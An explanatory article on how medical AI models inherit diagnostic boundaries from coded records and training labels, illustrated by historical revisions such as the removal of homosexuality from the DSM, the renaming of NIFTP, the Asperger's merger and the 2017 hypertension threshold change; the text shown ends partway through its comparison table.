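# Medical AI and Disputed Diagnostic Categories: How Models Could Entrench Them and How to Keep Them Open to Revision

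## How a diagnosis becomes the answer a model learns

A diagnostic category is a named condition with rules for who has it, such as autism spectrum disorder or hypertension. Committees of clinicians and researchers write the rules, and later committees change them because new evidence comes in and views shift about which states are harmful, abnormal or worth treating. In 1973, for example, American psychiatrists stopped listing homosexuality as a mental disorder. Many medical AI models learn from diagnoses that doctors made under the rules in force at the time. When the rules change, these models may keep applying the old ones, and heavy reliance on the models may make the old rules harder to replace. The seriousness of this risk depends partly on what a model learns from, which is usually several steps removed from the patient.

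### Categories, criteria and thresholds

Diagnostic criteria are the written requirements a patient must meet to receive a diagnosis, such as symptoms, test results or a minimum duration. Many include a threshold, the value at which a requirement is met. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, uses the example of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the antibody-making plasma cells in bone marrow. Under the World Health Organization's 2022 criteria, the diagnosis requires at least 10% clonal plasma cells (cells descended from a single abnormal one) in the marrow. Applying this threshold still takes judgement. Plasma cells range from normal to highly abnormal in appearance, and experienced haematologists classify the borderline ones differently, so two of them can read the same slide and disagree about whether the patient reaches 10%.

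Better microscopy or stricter training might narrow that disagreement, but neither could settle where the line ought to be, because that also depends on how one weighs the harm of treating too early against the harm of treating too late. A category is value-laden if its boundary rests partly on such a judgement, as most thresholds do to some degree. It is contested if informed clinicians, researchers or the people it describes dispute its existence, boundary or meaning, which is true of far fewer thresholds.

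The standard reference for mental disorders is the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, which lists criteria for each condition. The current version, DSM-5-TR, dates from 2022. In *At the Crossroads Between Psychiatry and Machine Learning*, Itani and Rossignol (2020) describe the manual as an attempt at a common language for diagnosis. They add that its criteria remain open to interpretation, although the Association has refined them through successive revisions.

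The ICD, the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, covers all of medicine, and its codes are used in records, statistics and payment. It began in 1900 with 180 diseases, according to *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software*. The American version, ICD-10-CM, reached 74,879 codes on 1 October 2026. That day's annual update added 190 codes, revised 4 and removed 30, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*. Nosology, the work of drawing up such classifications, is continuous, but this update changed only about 0.3% of the codes.

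A clinician has to name a condition to treat it, and others who need to count, compare or pay for patients have found it easiest to reuse that name, usually as a code. In the United States, Medicare, the public insurance for older people, has used these codes to determine payment for hospital stays since 1983. An algorithm groups stays by the resources they are likely to consume, and codes for serious accompanying conditions can move a patient into a higher-paying group. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* describes how hospitals there get part of their funding through the same codes that are used to measure the volume and quality of their care. Researchers also search the codes to find patients for their studies.

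A US statute, HIPAA, also requires those who assign the codes to follow the rules that two federal health agencies, CMS and NCHS, set out in the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026). A diagnosis can also decide whether someone qualifies for a disability benefit. A committee that changes a diagnostic boundary for clinical reasons therefore affects payments, statistics and entitlements as well.

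### One patient's path from consultation to label

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman comes to an American emergency department with palpitations. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, shows a fast rhythm. The doctor thinks it is atrial flutter, though atrial fibrillation, a related disturbance, would fit almost as well. The patient spends two nights on a ward, the rhythm settles, and she goes home with a diagnosis of "probable atrial flutter".

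Information is first lost when somebody writes the note. The note may leave out anything the patient mentioned that did not seem relevant to her heart, along with the doctor's reasons for preferring flutter. Increasingly, the first draft is written by an ambient scribe, a program that listens to the consultation, and the clinician then checks it. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) reports a comparison of two such scribes with ordinary note-writing in outpatient clinics, in which both scribes still produced clinically significant inaccuracies.

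A coder then reads the signed note and picks a code from the list, here I48.92, "unspecified atrial flutter". The coder drops the word "probable", as the rules require. RACmonitor's *Don't be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses* quotes the American instruction for hospital inpatients, under which coders treat a condition that the doctor called probable, suspected or likely at discharge as if it were established. The rule does not apply to outpatient services, so the same uncertain diagnosis can be coded as flutter on a ward and as palpitations in a clinic.

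The code also leaves out the details particular to her case. BenBassat (2019), in *Disease Labeling via Machine Learning is NOT quite the same*, points out that two patients can share a label which every expert would accept and still need different treatment, and that doctors write notes to record what the label leaves out. A code doesn't show which criteria the doctor applied, if any. In *Final diagnoses and probability of new reason-for-encounter at an urban clinic*, physicians at a Japanese clinic entered diagnostic codes on their own clinical judgement. The study set no diagnostic criteria and did not require tests to confirm the diagnoses.

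It is hard to measure how often the code is wrong, because someone has to decide what the right one was. In *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, Tran, Tham and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers, an emergency physician and a nursing research fellow, grade the codes from 300 visits to Tasmania's four public emergency departments. The reviewers gave the same grade in 69.3% of visits, with a kappa of 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they agreed, they graded 66.8% of codes as correct and 4.3% as clearly incorrect. Just over half of the rest were acceptable but too general for audit or research.

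These figures may overstate the codes' accuracy, since they exclude visits on which the reviewers disagreed, and both reviewers could see the clinician's code while grading it. On the other hand, earlier studies found emergency clinicians' coding to be 81% to 97% accurate, and the Tasmanian sample covers a few afternoons in one January. In these departments, any clinician may code any patient, including one they never treated, and the system does not record who entered the code, which matters to anyone training a model on such codes.

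Even for heart attack, which should be an easier case because a blood test helps to establish it, codes caught between 36% and 94% of cases in validation studies that *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* cites. The share depended partly on whether researchers counted "possible" heart attacks and whether they looked at the main diagnosis or the secondary ones.

The woman's code next enters a dataset. Suppose it is MIMIC-IV, a public research database drawn from the records of one American hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (2023) introduced the database. According to its documentation, the diagnosis table, *diagnoses_icd*, contains the diagnoses for which the hospital billed each patient. Billing rules affect even the order of the entries. For example, sepsis, a life-threatening response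 to infection, has to be listed second, after the infectious agent.

If nobody bills for a condition, the data has no row for it, and the patient looks the same as one who doesn't have it. *A software package for efficient patient trajectory analysis* gives examples of such gaps in ICD-10 records generally, including sepsis that staff treated urgently but never coded afterward. It also reports that some patients on therapy for advanced cancer still had an early-stage code in their records.

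In the last step, the row becomes a label, the answer attached to a training example. Strodthoff, Lopez Alcaraz and Haverkamp (2024), in *MIMIC-IV-ECG-Ext-ICD*, linked the ECGs in MIMIC to the discharge codes of the stay in which they were recorded. They converted ICD-9 codes to the newer ICD-10-CM, cut each code to at most five digits, added the broader parent codes and discarded any code that occurred fewer than 2,000 times, which left 1,076 codes. The woman's first ECG is now labeled positive for I48.92 and its parents, I48.9 and I48. An ECG from her second day, when her heart was beating normally, has the same labels. Nobody reassessed the older patients when their ICD-9 codes were converted, and a rare condition appears only under its parent category, if at all.

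Strodthoff and colleagues call the result "clinical ground truth" because a discharge diagnosis can draw on the whole admission, whereas most public ECG collections rely on someone annotating the traces afterwards. In this woman's case, the "ground truth" is a billed diagnosis that one doctor thought probable.

### What training does with the label

Ground truth is the set of labels that developers treat as correct when they train and score a model. Developers usually build diagnostic classifiers with supervised learning. They give the model many examples, each pairing an input (an ECG, a scan, a list of test results) with its label. The model predicts a label for each input. The training procedure then measures how far the prediction is from the given label and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. After many adjustments, the model can label inputs that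 were not in the training data.

Suppose that 100 patients in the data have indistinguishable ECGs and that 70 of them are labelled as having flutter. Under the standard error measures, a model minimises its error by outputting 0.7 for such an ECG. That number estimates how often the clinicians whose diagnoses are in the data, using the criteria they applied, diagnosed flutter in patients like these. Test scores will not reveal any gap between that estimate and a patient's actual condition, because the test labels normally come from the same source. As Gitau remarks, 94% accuracy on such a test does not mean that the model matches clinical reality 94% of the time.

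Labels commissioned from experts don't depend on billing clerks, but they still reflect how each expert applies the diagnostic standard. A model trained on one annotator's labels learns that annotator's version of the standard. A majority vote turns a split decision into a definite answer, and pooling data from several hospitals mixes their local conventions without recording which hospital used which. In psychiatry, Itani and Rossignol argue that machine-learning studies need not follow the DSM's categories, since the labels are themselves heterogeneous.

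Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, extend the argument to all of machine learning by claiming that every ground truth is a human construction. People decide which sources of knowledge count, how to interpret an observation, which values to record and who may assign or check them. Different decisions could have produced a different dataset for the same task. One of their examples is a widely used dataset of mushroom descriptions labelled "edible" or "poisonous". The labels came from a field guide that also listed mushrooms of unknown edibility, which the dataset's makers cautiously grouped with the poisonous ones. Researchers have treated the two classes as fact ever since, and the data no longer show which mushrooms were the unknown ones. The coding rule for "probable" diagnoses similarly hides the uncertainty about the woman's flutter by recording it as present.

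Högberg and colleagues accept that more data may improve performance across settings, but argue that no amount of data removes the choices. That seems right, particularly where the new data are labelled by the same rule. But "constructed" covers two situations. A mushroom is poisonous or not, whatever the table contains, so a toxicologist could in principle correct the labels. No laboratory could correct the 10% threshold in the definition of myeloma in this way, because somebody has to choose it, although research on how patients fare can inform the choice. Cleaner labels help with the mushrooms, but for a contested category the developer also has to know who set the boundary the labels follow, and when.

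Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire diagnostic boundaries in another way. Their first stage of training needs no labelled cases. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts it to make the word that actually follows more likely. Textbooks, guidelines, journal articles and patients' forum posts all contain passages in which a description leads to a diagnosis, and a model that predicts such passages well has in effect learned where their writers drew the boundary. This can happen without any developer choosing one definition. The training data includes texts from before and after a definition was revised, and the older definition may well appear in more of them.

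In a later stage of training, people compare the model's answers, and the model is adjusted towards those they prefer. Högberg and colleagues cite the developers who tuned a version of GPT-3, an early language model, in this way. The developers warned that the 40 contractors they employed did not represent the range of people the model would affect. The warning was not about diagnosis, and it does not establish how far raters' preferences move a diagnostic boundary. Language models do have an advantage over classifiers with a fixed set of labels, because a user can include the current criteria in the question, but whether the model then follows them needs to be tested.

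### How widely doctors use these tools

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of those who answered the question on use, 72% had brought at least one AI application into their practice. The report's headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who were only aware of such tools. Seventeen percent used AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, and 28% used it to document billing codes, charts or visit notes. By November, a survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, found that more than half of US physicians were using AI every day. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) describes how AI use spread from administrative work into clinical decision support, such as searching the medical literature.

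Hospitals have been especially quick to adopt AI that writes clinical notes. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals using Epic's record systems had adopted an ambient scribe by June 2025. That figure overstates adoption, because it includes every hospital in a health system that was still installing one. Adoption also doesn't mean regular use. In the study behind Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, only 32% of users turned the scribe on for more than half of their visits. Scribes matter at least as much for diagnostic categories as diagnostic tools do, because coders assign diagnosis codes by reading the note.

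### Three meanings of freezing

The worry that AI could entrench a diagnostic category covers three separate effects, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A model lags when it keeps applying an old boundary after a committee has revised the category. If the myeloma threshold rose from 10% to 15%, a lagging model would still flag a patient at 12%. Patients who have the condition under one definition but not the other are discordant cases, and the direct way to detect lag is to run the model on them. The remedy is largely technical and consists of relabelling old records under the new definition and then retraining the model.

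Reinforcement means that using a model makes records and clinical practice conform more closely to the diagnostic boundary the model learned. If an AI scribe rewrote a patient's atypical story in the standard phrases of the current criteria, later researchers would find fewer atypical patients in the records. Testing the model alone cannot reveal this effect, so researchers have to compare records and practice with and without the tool. Retraining on the newest records could strengthen the effect, so preventing it requires a supply of diagnoses that clinicians made without the model's help.

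In the third effect, raised cost of revision, a category becomes harder to change because models, approvals and payments depend on the old version. A committee might put off splitting one condition into two if every manufacturer would then need new approval and every hospital new software. Evidence for this effect would have to come from how committees, regulators and insurers behave. The safeguards are rules about who must update a model, who approves the update and who pays for it.

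## How diagnostic categories have been removed, merged and redrawn

Committees change diagnostic categories in several ways, and each affects a model's training labels differently. When a committee lowers a blood-pressure threshold, a developer who kept the readings can recalculate every label. When it deletes a condition, the old positive labels no longer correspond to a recognized diagnosis. When it splits a condition, the old labels don't show which new group a patient belongs to. Anyone responsible for a model therefore needs to know which kind of change could affect the category it predicts.

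### Homosexuality leaves the list of disorders

The first edition of the DSM, in 1952, classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance". The second, in 1968, moved it to the "sexual deviations", where its entry consisted of a name and the code 302.0, with no criteria. *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) traces the diagnosis to psychoanalysts who came to treat heterosexuality as the only biological norm, departing from Freud, who had written that homosexuality "cannot be classified as an illness".

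Much of the evidence against classifying homosexuality as a disorder was already old when psychiatrists acted on it. In the 1940s and 1950s Alfred Kinsey and his colleagues interviewed thousands of people who were not psychiatric patients and found that homosexual behaviour was far more common than psychiatrists believed. Kinsey's best-known figure, 10%, was too high, and Drescher gives 1% to 4% as the current estimate. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published psychological test results for 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men, none of them patients. Experts who rated the results without knowing the men's sexual orientation found no difference between the groups (*Courageous Actions Led to Removal of Homosexuality as a Diagnosis in DSM*, Psychiatric News, 2019).

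Psychiatrists of the time held that all gay men were severely disturbed, and a few counterexamples are enough to refute that claim. Thirty men per group are far too few, however, to show how common psychological disturbance was among gay men. Clinicians had based their view on their own patients, and some theorists had relied on prisoners. A hospital database has the same gap because it omits people who never went to the hospital.

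American psychiatrists mostly ignored this research until activists forced them to consider it. After the Stonewall riots of 1969, gay and lesbian activists disrupted the American Psychiatric Association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. They then won places on its panels, where they described the stigma that the diagnosis caused. In 1972 the psychiatrist John Fryer, wearing a rubber mask, told the meeting that he was gay. Drescher considers activism the most significant cause of the change. Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality*, add that some psychiatrists had thought the diagnosis was humane because it treated homosexuality as an illness rather than a sin or a crime. They were shocked to learn that others were using it to justify discrimination.

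Robert Spitzer, a member of the American Psychiatric Association's task force on nomenclature, made the case for removing homosexuality as a diagnosis in the Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973). Under the general test he proposed, a condition counts as a psychiatric disorder only if it regularly causes distress or accompanies some general impairment in social functioning. Many gay people were satisfied with their orientation and functioned well, so homosexuality in itself did not meet this test. The only remaining ground for the diagnosis was that gay people did not function heterosexually, which society and many psychiatrists considered the optimum. Spitzer argued that if falling short of an optimum were enough, the manual would also have to list celibacy, racism and vegetarianism.

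The research supported this argument by showing that contented, well-functioning gay people existed, but it could not show that distress and impairment were the right test. Spitzer presented the proposal as neutral and denied that it made homosexuality "normal" or as valuable as heterosexuality. By 1981, in *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III*, he was arguing that the dispute had always been about the value of heterosexuality, not about any fact concerning homosexuality. Drescher calls the test "novel", and Spitzer had arrived at it while working on this case. That makes it look somewhat tailored, though Spitzer admitted that a few other listed conditions, such as mild voyeurism, might fail it too.

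Accounts differ on how the proposal was approved. Drescher writes that the nomenclature committee accepted Spitzer's reasoning and that other bodies then reviewed it. According to Zachar and Kendler, Spitzer expected the committee to refuse, so he bypassed it and sought support from three other committees. The trustees voted for removal on 15 December 1973, with two abstentions and no votes against, according to Alturi's *Behind the movement that brought homosexuality and psychiatry's power to a vote*.

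Opponents, many of them psychoanalysts, then petitioned for a referendum of the members. The APA Foundation's *APA Official Ballot for Amendments Referendum* records 5,854 votes for the trustees' decision and 3,810 against, with 367 abstentions. *8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness* (Kihss, 1974) puts the electorate at 17,910, which makes the turnout 56%, although some opponents later said that only a quarter of those eligible had voted. The eight psychiatrists complained that a gay rights organisation had conceived and paid for a letter, signed by leaders of the Association, that urged members to uphold the decision.

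Critics have cited the referendum ever since as proof that psychiatrists decide what is an illness by vote. Zachar and Kendler compare it with astronomers' 2006 vote that Pluto was not a planet, and defend both outcomes. They think a profession should leave such disagreements open where possible, and that when it must decide, well-informed experts should do so after consulting widely, through a process their colleagues consider fair. Psychiatrists are less able to wait than astronomers, because patients come for treatment and insurers ask for diagnostic codes.

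Nobody counted how many people the decision affected, though the *Chicago Gay Crusader* ran the headline "20,000,000 Gay People Cured!" Some gay people could still be diagnosed, because the DSM now contained "sexual orientation disturbance", a diagnosis for people who were disturbed by their attraction to their own sex or wished to change it. Spitzer kept the code 302.0 for continuity, so the same code has different meanings in records from 1972 and 1976. The manual's definition of the parent category, "sexual deviations", still covered anyone attracted mainly to "objects other than people of the opposite sex". According to a footnote, this definition was inconsistent with the change but would remain "for the time being".

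In 1980 the third edition of the DSM replaced sexual orientation disturbance with "ego-dystonic homosexuality", meaning homosexuality unwanted by the person who has it. Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height also had a disorder, and the American Psychiatric Association dropped the diagnosis in 1987, but distress about sexual orientation remained as an example under a catch-all category until 2013. According to Psychiatric News, the US government was still refusing entry to gay people on the ground of "mental illness" in 1989.

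The World Health Organization removed homosexuality from the ICD in 1990 but introduced a group of related codes, F66, which included "ego-dystonic sexual orientation". Cochran, Drescher and colleagues reviewed these codes for the organisation in *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation* (2014). They found no scientific publications on two of the diagnoses, and no peer-reviewed mention of ego-dystonic homosexuality after 1995. No member state routinely reported the codes. One argument for keeping them was that a psychiatric diagnosis might save someone from execution in countries where homosexual acts carry the death penalty, but the reviewers could not establish that anyone had ever used this defence. They recommended deleting the codes, and the ICD-11, which took effect in 2022, almost half a century after the trustees' vote, does not include them.

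*Proposals for Paraphilic Disorders in the International Classification of Diseases* reports that the same WHO group proposed deleting fetishism and sadomasochism because consensual or solitary practices need not involve harm, distress or impairment. By then, Spitzer's test was being applied beyond the case for which he devised it.

### A thyroid tumour loses the name cancer

Papillary carcinoma is the most common thyroid cancer, and pathologists recognise it mainly by the appearance of its cell nuclei. From the 1970s they gave the same diagnosis to tumours that had such nuclei but grew as small follicles inside a capsule, whether or not they were invasive. *Nomenclature Revision for Encapsulated Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma* (Nikiforov, Seethala and colleagues, 2016) estimated that this encapsulated variant had become two to three times as common over two or three decades.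 It made up 10% to 20% of thyroid cancers in Europe and North America. Studies suggested that these tumours rarely spread, but most patients received the treatment for ordinary thyroid cancer, which can mean removing the whole gland and giving radioactive iodine.

In 2012 the US National Cancer Institute held a conference on overdiagnosis, and some participants afterwards called for dropping the word "cancer" where the evidence supported a milder name. A working group of the Endocrine Pathology Society reviewed the thyroid tumour. Its 24 pathologists, from seven countries, independently examined digitised slides without knowing the patients' outcomes. They then agreed on common criteria over eight weeks of teleconferences. Under these criteria they excluded 28 of the original 138 supposedly non-invasive cases, and they also removed one duplicate.

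All 109 patients whose thyroid tumours had not invaded the capsule or a blood vessel were alive and free of disease after 10 to 26 years. Of the 101 patients whose tumours had done so, 12 had an adverse outcome, and two of these died of the disease. The researchers therefore renamed the non-invasive tumour "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features", or NIFTP.

The perfect record of the 109 patients is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. The group included only patients with at least ten years of follow-up and no radioactive iodine, which could have excluded anyone who died early or whose disease returned and needed that treatment. Even without such selection, zero events among 109 people are compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. Only 67 had just one lobe of the thyroid removed, so the others provide less evidence about outcomes after minimal surgery.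 Earlier reports provide better support, with recurrence in 2 of 352 such tumours, one of them after incomplete removal.

Most of the tumour samples tested carried mutations that marked them as true neoplasms, and Nikiforov and colleagues thought NIFTP was probably a precursor of the invasive form. The panel had to judge how small a risk must be before the word "cancer" does more harm than good, given the fear it causes and the surgery and radioactive iodine that follow. In UPMC's announcement, Nikiforov said that, to his knowledge, this was the first time in the modern era that a type of cancer had been reclassified as a non-cancer.

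The World Health Organization quickly adopted the new name, in its 2017 classification of endocrine tumours, but the number of patients affected was harder to predict. Nikiforov and colleagues had found that NIFTP accounted for 18.6% of papillary carcinomas, and they expected the change to affect more than 45,000 patients a year worldwide. Press reports put the American share at about 10,000. Wu and Hou (2025) report in *Non‐Invasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm With Papillary‐Like Nuclear Features (NIFTPs)* that a later meta-analysis of 50 studies put NIFTP's share of papillary carcinomas at 6.0%, which would still spare over 30,000 people a year a cancer diagnosis. The share was above 9% in North America and Europe and 2.1% in Asia. Part of that gap may be biological, but *Noninvasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm with Papillary-like Nuclear Features (NIFTP)* also points to different thresholds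 for calling nuclei papillary in American, Japanese and Korean practice.

The first version of the criteria was too loose. Most follow-up studies found no harm, but in two, 6% of patients whose tumours met the criteria had adverse outcomes, including spread to lymph nodes or distant organs. Some of these tumours contained a few papillae, the finger-like growths typical of ordinary papillary carcinoma, which the 2016 rule allowed up to 1%. In 2018 Nikiforov and other specialists changed the rule to allow no well-formed papillae. The criteria were also too narrow in one respect. The original study had included no tumours under a centimetre, so pathologists went on calling many of these carcinomas, and some patients had their whole thyroid removed unnecessarily. The 2022 WHO classification extended the category to these small tumours.

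Pathologists still have to recognise the tumour, so the working group devised a score from 0 to 3 for its nuclei. A diagnosis of NIFTP requires a 2 or 3. In *Validation of Nuclear Scoring for NIFTP*, Thompson reports an average kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.626 between observers. *Interobserver and intraobserver variation* reports a kappa of only 0.452 among nine Asian thyroid specialists who assessed 30 lesions.

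The revision also made the diagnosis depend less on the nuclei and more on invasion, on which agreement can be worse. In *Can we improve the diagnosis of invasion in encapsulated follicular-patterned thyroid tumors?*, Mansour, Chaltiel and colleagues (2025) asked 211 pathologists and trainees to judge marked areas in 69 tumours. The choices were certain or doubtful invasion of the capsule, certain or doubtful invasion of a blood vessel, and no invasion. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20. It rose to 0.25 after a training lecture and was 0.24 three months later. Mansour and colleagues deliberately chose difficult tumours, so routine agreement is presumably better. But the three experts who supplied the reference answers initially reached a kappa of only 0.33, and participants who saw more thyroid cases each year did no better than the rest. If a developer relabelled old slides as NIFTP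 or cancer, the labels would reflect this disagreement in the borderline cases, where accurate labels matter most.

The renaming also changed the measured performance of existing diagnostic tests. Before surgery, doctors can run genetic tests on cells from a thyroid nodule to estimate whether it is malignant. Developers had validated the main tests when the tumour still counted as cancer, so a positive result that had been correct could now be a false positive. *Thyroid Nodule Molecular Testing* describes one group of patients in which 42% of nodules that tested positive on ThyroSeq v2 were malignant when NIFTP counted as cancer, compared with 33% when it counted as benign.

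### Asperger's disorder merges into autism

In 1994 the DSM's fourth edition introduced Asperger's disorder for people who had the social difficulties and restricted interests of autism but no significant delay in language or cognitive development. It stood beside autistic disorder and a residual diagnosis for cases that fitted neither. Clinicians had trouble telling the three apart. *A Multisite Study of the Clinical Diagnosis of Different Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Lord, Petkova and colleagues, 2012) compared diagnoses for 2,102 children and adolescents at 12 university centres. Children's scores on standard measures were similar across the centres, but the centres gave the three diagnoses in very different proportions, so a child's diagnosis depended heavily on which centre the family went to.

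In the DSM-5, published in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association merged autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder and pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified into autism spectrum disorder. Clinicians had not distinguished the three reliably, which was a reason to merge them, but it didn't settle how much weight to give the concerns of people who identified with the name Asperger's or feared losing services. The association told clinicians to give the new diagnosis to anyone with a well-established diagnosis of one of the three, but this did not protect people who had not yet been diagnosed.

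In *Potential Impact of DSM-5 Criteria on Autism Spectrum Disorder Prevalence Estimates* (2014), Maenner, Rice and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) applied the new criteria to the records of 6,577 children whom the agency had counted as autistic under the old ones. About 81% still qualified, and the estimated prevalence for 2008 fell from 11.3 to 10.0 per 1,000. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because the clinicians who wrote the records had no reason to note features that only the later criteria required. The CDC's estimate still rose after the definition narrowed, reaching about 1 in 31 eight-year-olds by 2022, though that figure reflects many influences besides the criteria.

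The American version of ICD-10 kept the international version's code for Asperger's syndrome, F84.5, after DSM-5 merged the diagnosis into autism spectrum disorder in 2013. A merger is fairly easy to handle for a model that only has to classify people as autistic or not, since a developer can map several old labels onto one new one. The exception is children who met the old criteria but not the new ones.

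Reversing the merger would be much harder, and some researchers and parents now want a new division. In 2021 a commission convened by *The Lancet* proposed the term "profound autism" for people aged eight or over who need round-the-clock access to a caregiver and who have either an IQ below 50 or little or no speech. *The Prevalence and Characteristics of Children With Profound Autism* (Hughes, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) found that 26.7% of autistic eight-year-olds in CDC data met a similar definition that left out the care requirement.

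The dispute was still open in 2026. Supporters of a separate label argue that a single spectrum hides the people with the greatest needs, whom researchers often leave out of studies because they cannot complete the tests. Opponents, including the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, say that support needs change over time and between settings, and that a separate label could lower expectations for those who receive it and deny help to those who don't. The proposed boundary also depends on IQ and speech, which many researchers regard as separate from autism itself. A record that contains only "autism spectrum disorder" doesn't show which side of that boundary a child would fall on, so a developer would need test scores and notes on speech and daily care.

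### A lower threshold for high blood pressure

Until 2017, American doctors generally diagnosed hypertension at a blood pressure of 140/90 mmHg. That year the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and several other professional bodies lowered the threshold to 130/80. They relied partly on long-term studies in which cardiovascular risk rose steadily with blood pressure, starting well below either threshold. They also used SPRINT, a trial in 9,361 adults at raised cardiovascular risk. Doctors in the trial aimed for a systolic pressure (the upper number) below 120 in half of the participants and below 140 in the rest. Heart attacks, strokes and related events occurred in 1.65% of the lower-target group per year and 2.19% of the higher-target group.

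SPRINT tested how far to lower blood pressure in people at high risk, and did not settle the reading at which a healthy 40-year-old should be diagnosed with hypertension. Risk rises continuously with blood pressure, so there is no natural boundary, and whoever sets the threshold has to weigh earlier prevention against side effects, cost and the burden of the label. The American Academy of Family Physicians weighed these differently and declined to endorse the guideline, objecting that the panel had relied too heavily on SPRINT and that the panel's chair had also chaired the trial's steering committee. European guidelines kept the threshold at 140/90.

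Muntner, Carey and colleagues (2018), in *Potential US Population Impact of the 2017 ACC/AHA High Blood Pressure Guideline*, calculated that the guideline raised the prevalence of high blood pressure among US adults from 31.9% to 45.6%. It reclassified about 31 million people as having the condition, though their bodies had not changed. Only about 4 million more adults qualified for medication, because the guideline recommended changes in diet and exercise for most of the newly diagnosed. The new definition would therefore change far more labels for a model that predicts the diagnosis than for one that predicts whether the guideline recommends drugs.

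A person with a stable blood pressure of 134/84 now has hypertension in Boston but not in Berlin, where the old threshold still applies. If a dataset includes the readings, a developer can apply either threshold. A developer can't tell from a diagnosis code alone which one the doctor used, and a doctor may have taken years to switch. A diagnosis can also change while the threshold stays the same. When American laboratories removed race from their kidney-function equations, some patients' results crossed an existing threshold.

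### Gender incongruence changes chapter

The ICD-10 listed "transsexualism" among the mental and behavioural disorders. The ICD-11 replaced it with "gender incongruence", a marked and persistent mismatch between a person's experienced gender and assigned sex, and put it in a new chapter on conditions related to sexual health. *The development of the ICD-11 chapter on mental disorders* (Volpe, 2017) explains that the planners created separate chapters for sexual health and for sleep partly to drop an obsolete division between "organic" and "non-organic" conditions.

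The case for moving gender incongruence out of the classification of mental disorders also concerned stigma and the source of patients' distress. *Removing transgender identity from the classification of mental disorders* (Robles, Fresán and colleagues, 2016) reports interviews with 250 transgender adults at a clinic in Mexico City. Social rejection and violence predicted their distress and impairment better than gender incongruence did. The participants were recalling their adolescence and all attended one clinic, so the result is at most suggestive about causes elsewhere, but it weakens the claim that distress is inherent to the condition.

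Some critics wanted the WHO to delete its diagnostic category for transgender people, as it had deleted homosexuality. But many transgender people seek hormones or surgery, and insurers and health services usually require a diagnosis before they pay. The WHO kept a category to preserve access to care but stopped calling it a mental disorder. This compromise left the separate diagnosis for children particularly controversial. Member states adopted the ICD-11 in 2019 and it took effect in 2022, though countries switch to it at their own pace. The DSM still contains "gender dysphoria", which requires distress or impairment, so a person with neither can meet the WHO's definition but not the DSM's.

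Moving the diagnosis to another chapter did not in itself require anyone to gain or lose it. The move can still have a large effect on software, because developers often group codes by their parent categories, as in the ECG dataset described in the previous section. A model that predicts "any mental disorder" would continue to include transgender patients until someone edited the grouping. The ICD-11 also reduced the required duration from two years to several months, so a developer who treated the old and new diagnoses as identical would misclassify some patients.

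### Postpartum psychosis has no entry of its own

Postpartum psychosis affects about one or two in every 1,000 women who give birth. It usually begins within two weeks of the birth, with delusions, confusion and rapid changes of mood, and without treatment it can lead to suicide or, rarely, to the killing of the child. The DSM does not list it as a separate disorder, so an American psychiatrist has to diagnose something else, such as bipolar disorder or brief psychotic disorder, and add the note "with peripartum onset". The ICD-10 and its American version have a code for it, so two records of the same illness may carry different diagnoses and have only the date of delivery in common.

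The American Psychiatric Association is now planning the next DSM, and in 2026 psychiatrists were arguing over whether to add postpartum psychosis as a separate diagnosis. Advocates say that doctors miss conditions the manual doesn't name, and that researchers cannot easily find patients scattered across several diagnoses. The main scientific objection is that many of these women turn out to have bipolar disorder, in which case a new category would split one illness into two. *Long-Term Outcomes of Postpartum Psychosis* (Gilden, Kamperman and colleagues, 2020) pooled six studies that followed women for more than a decade, and found that somewhat under half had no later episodes except after childbirth. That result partly supports each side, and choosing between them depends partly on whether the manual should mainly reflect causes or help doctors recognise an emergency.

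A missing diagnostic category is hard to detect from the dataset alone because its absence doesn't make any label wrong. A model can score well on every diagnosis in the dataset even though it cannot output the missing one.

### The cases compared

| Category | What changed | Who decided | People affected | What remained of the old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | Removed as a disorder, 1973 | APA trustees, upheld by a members' vote; later the WHO | Nobody counted | Successor diagnoses in the DSM until 1987, related ICD codes until the ICD-11 |
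| NIFTP | Lost the name cancer, 2016 | Specialist working group, then the WHO | First estimate over 45,000 a year worldwide, later over 30,000 | Tumours under 1 cm often still called cancer until 2022 |
| Asperger's disorder | Merged into autism spectrum disorder, 2013 | APA | About 19% of children counted under the old criteria did not meet the new ones | A separate code in the ICD-10 |
| Profound autism | Proposed split | Undecided | About 27% of autistic eight-year-olds in CDC data | The single spectrum still stands |
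| Hypertension | Threshold lowered from 140/90 to 130/80, 2017 | US cardiology bodies | About 31 million more US adults | 140/90 still current in Europe |
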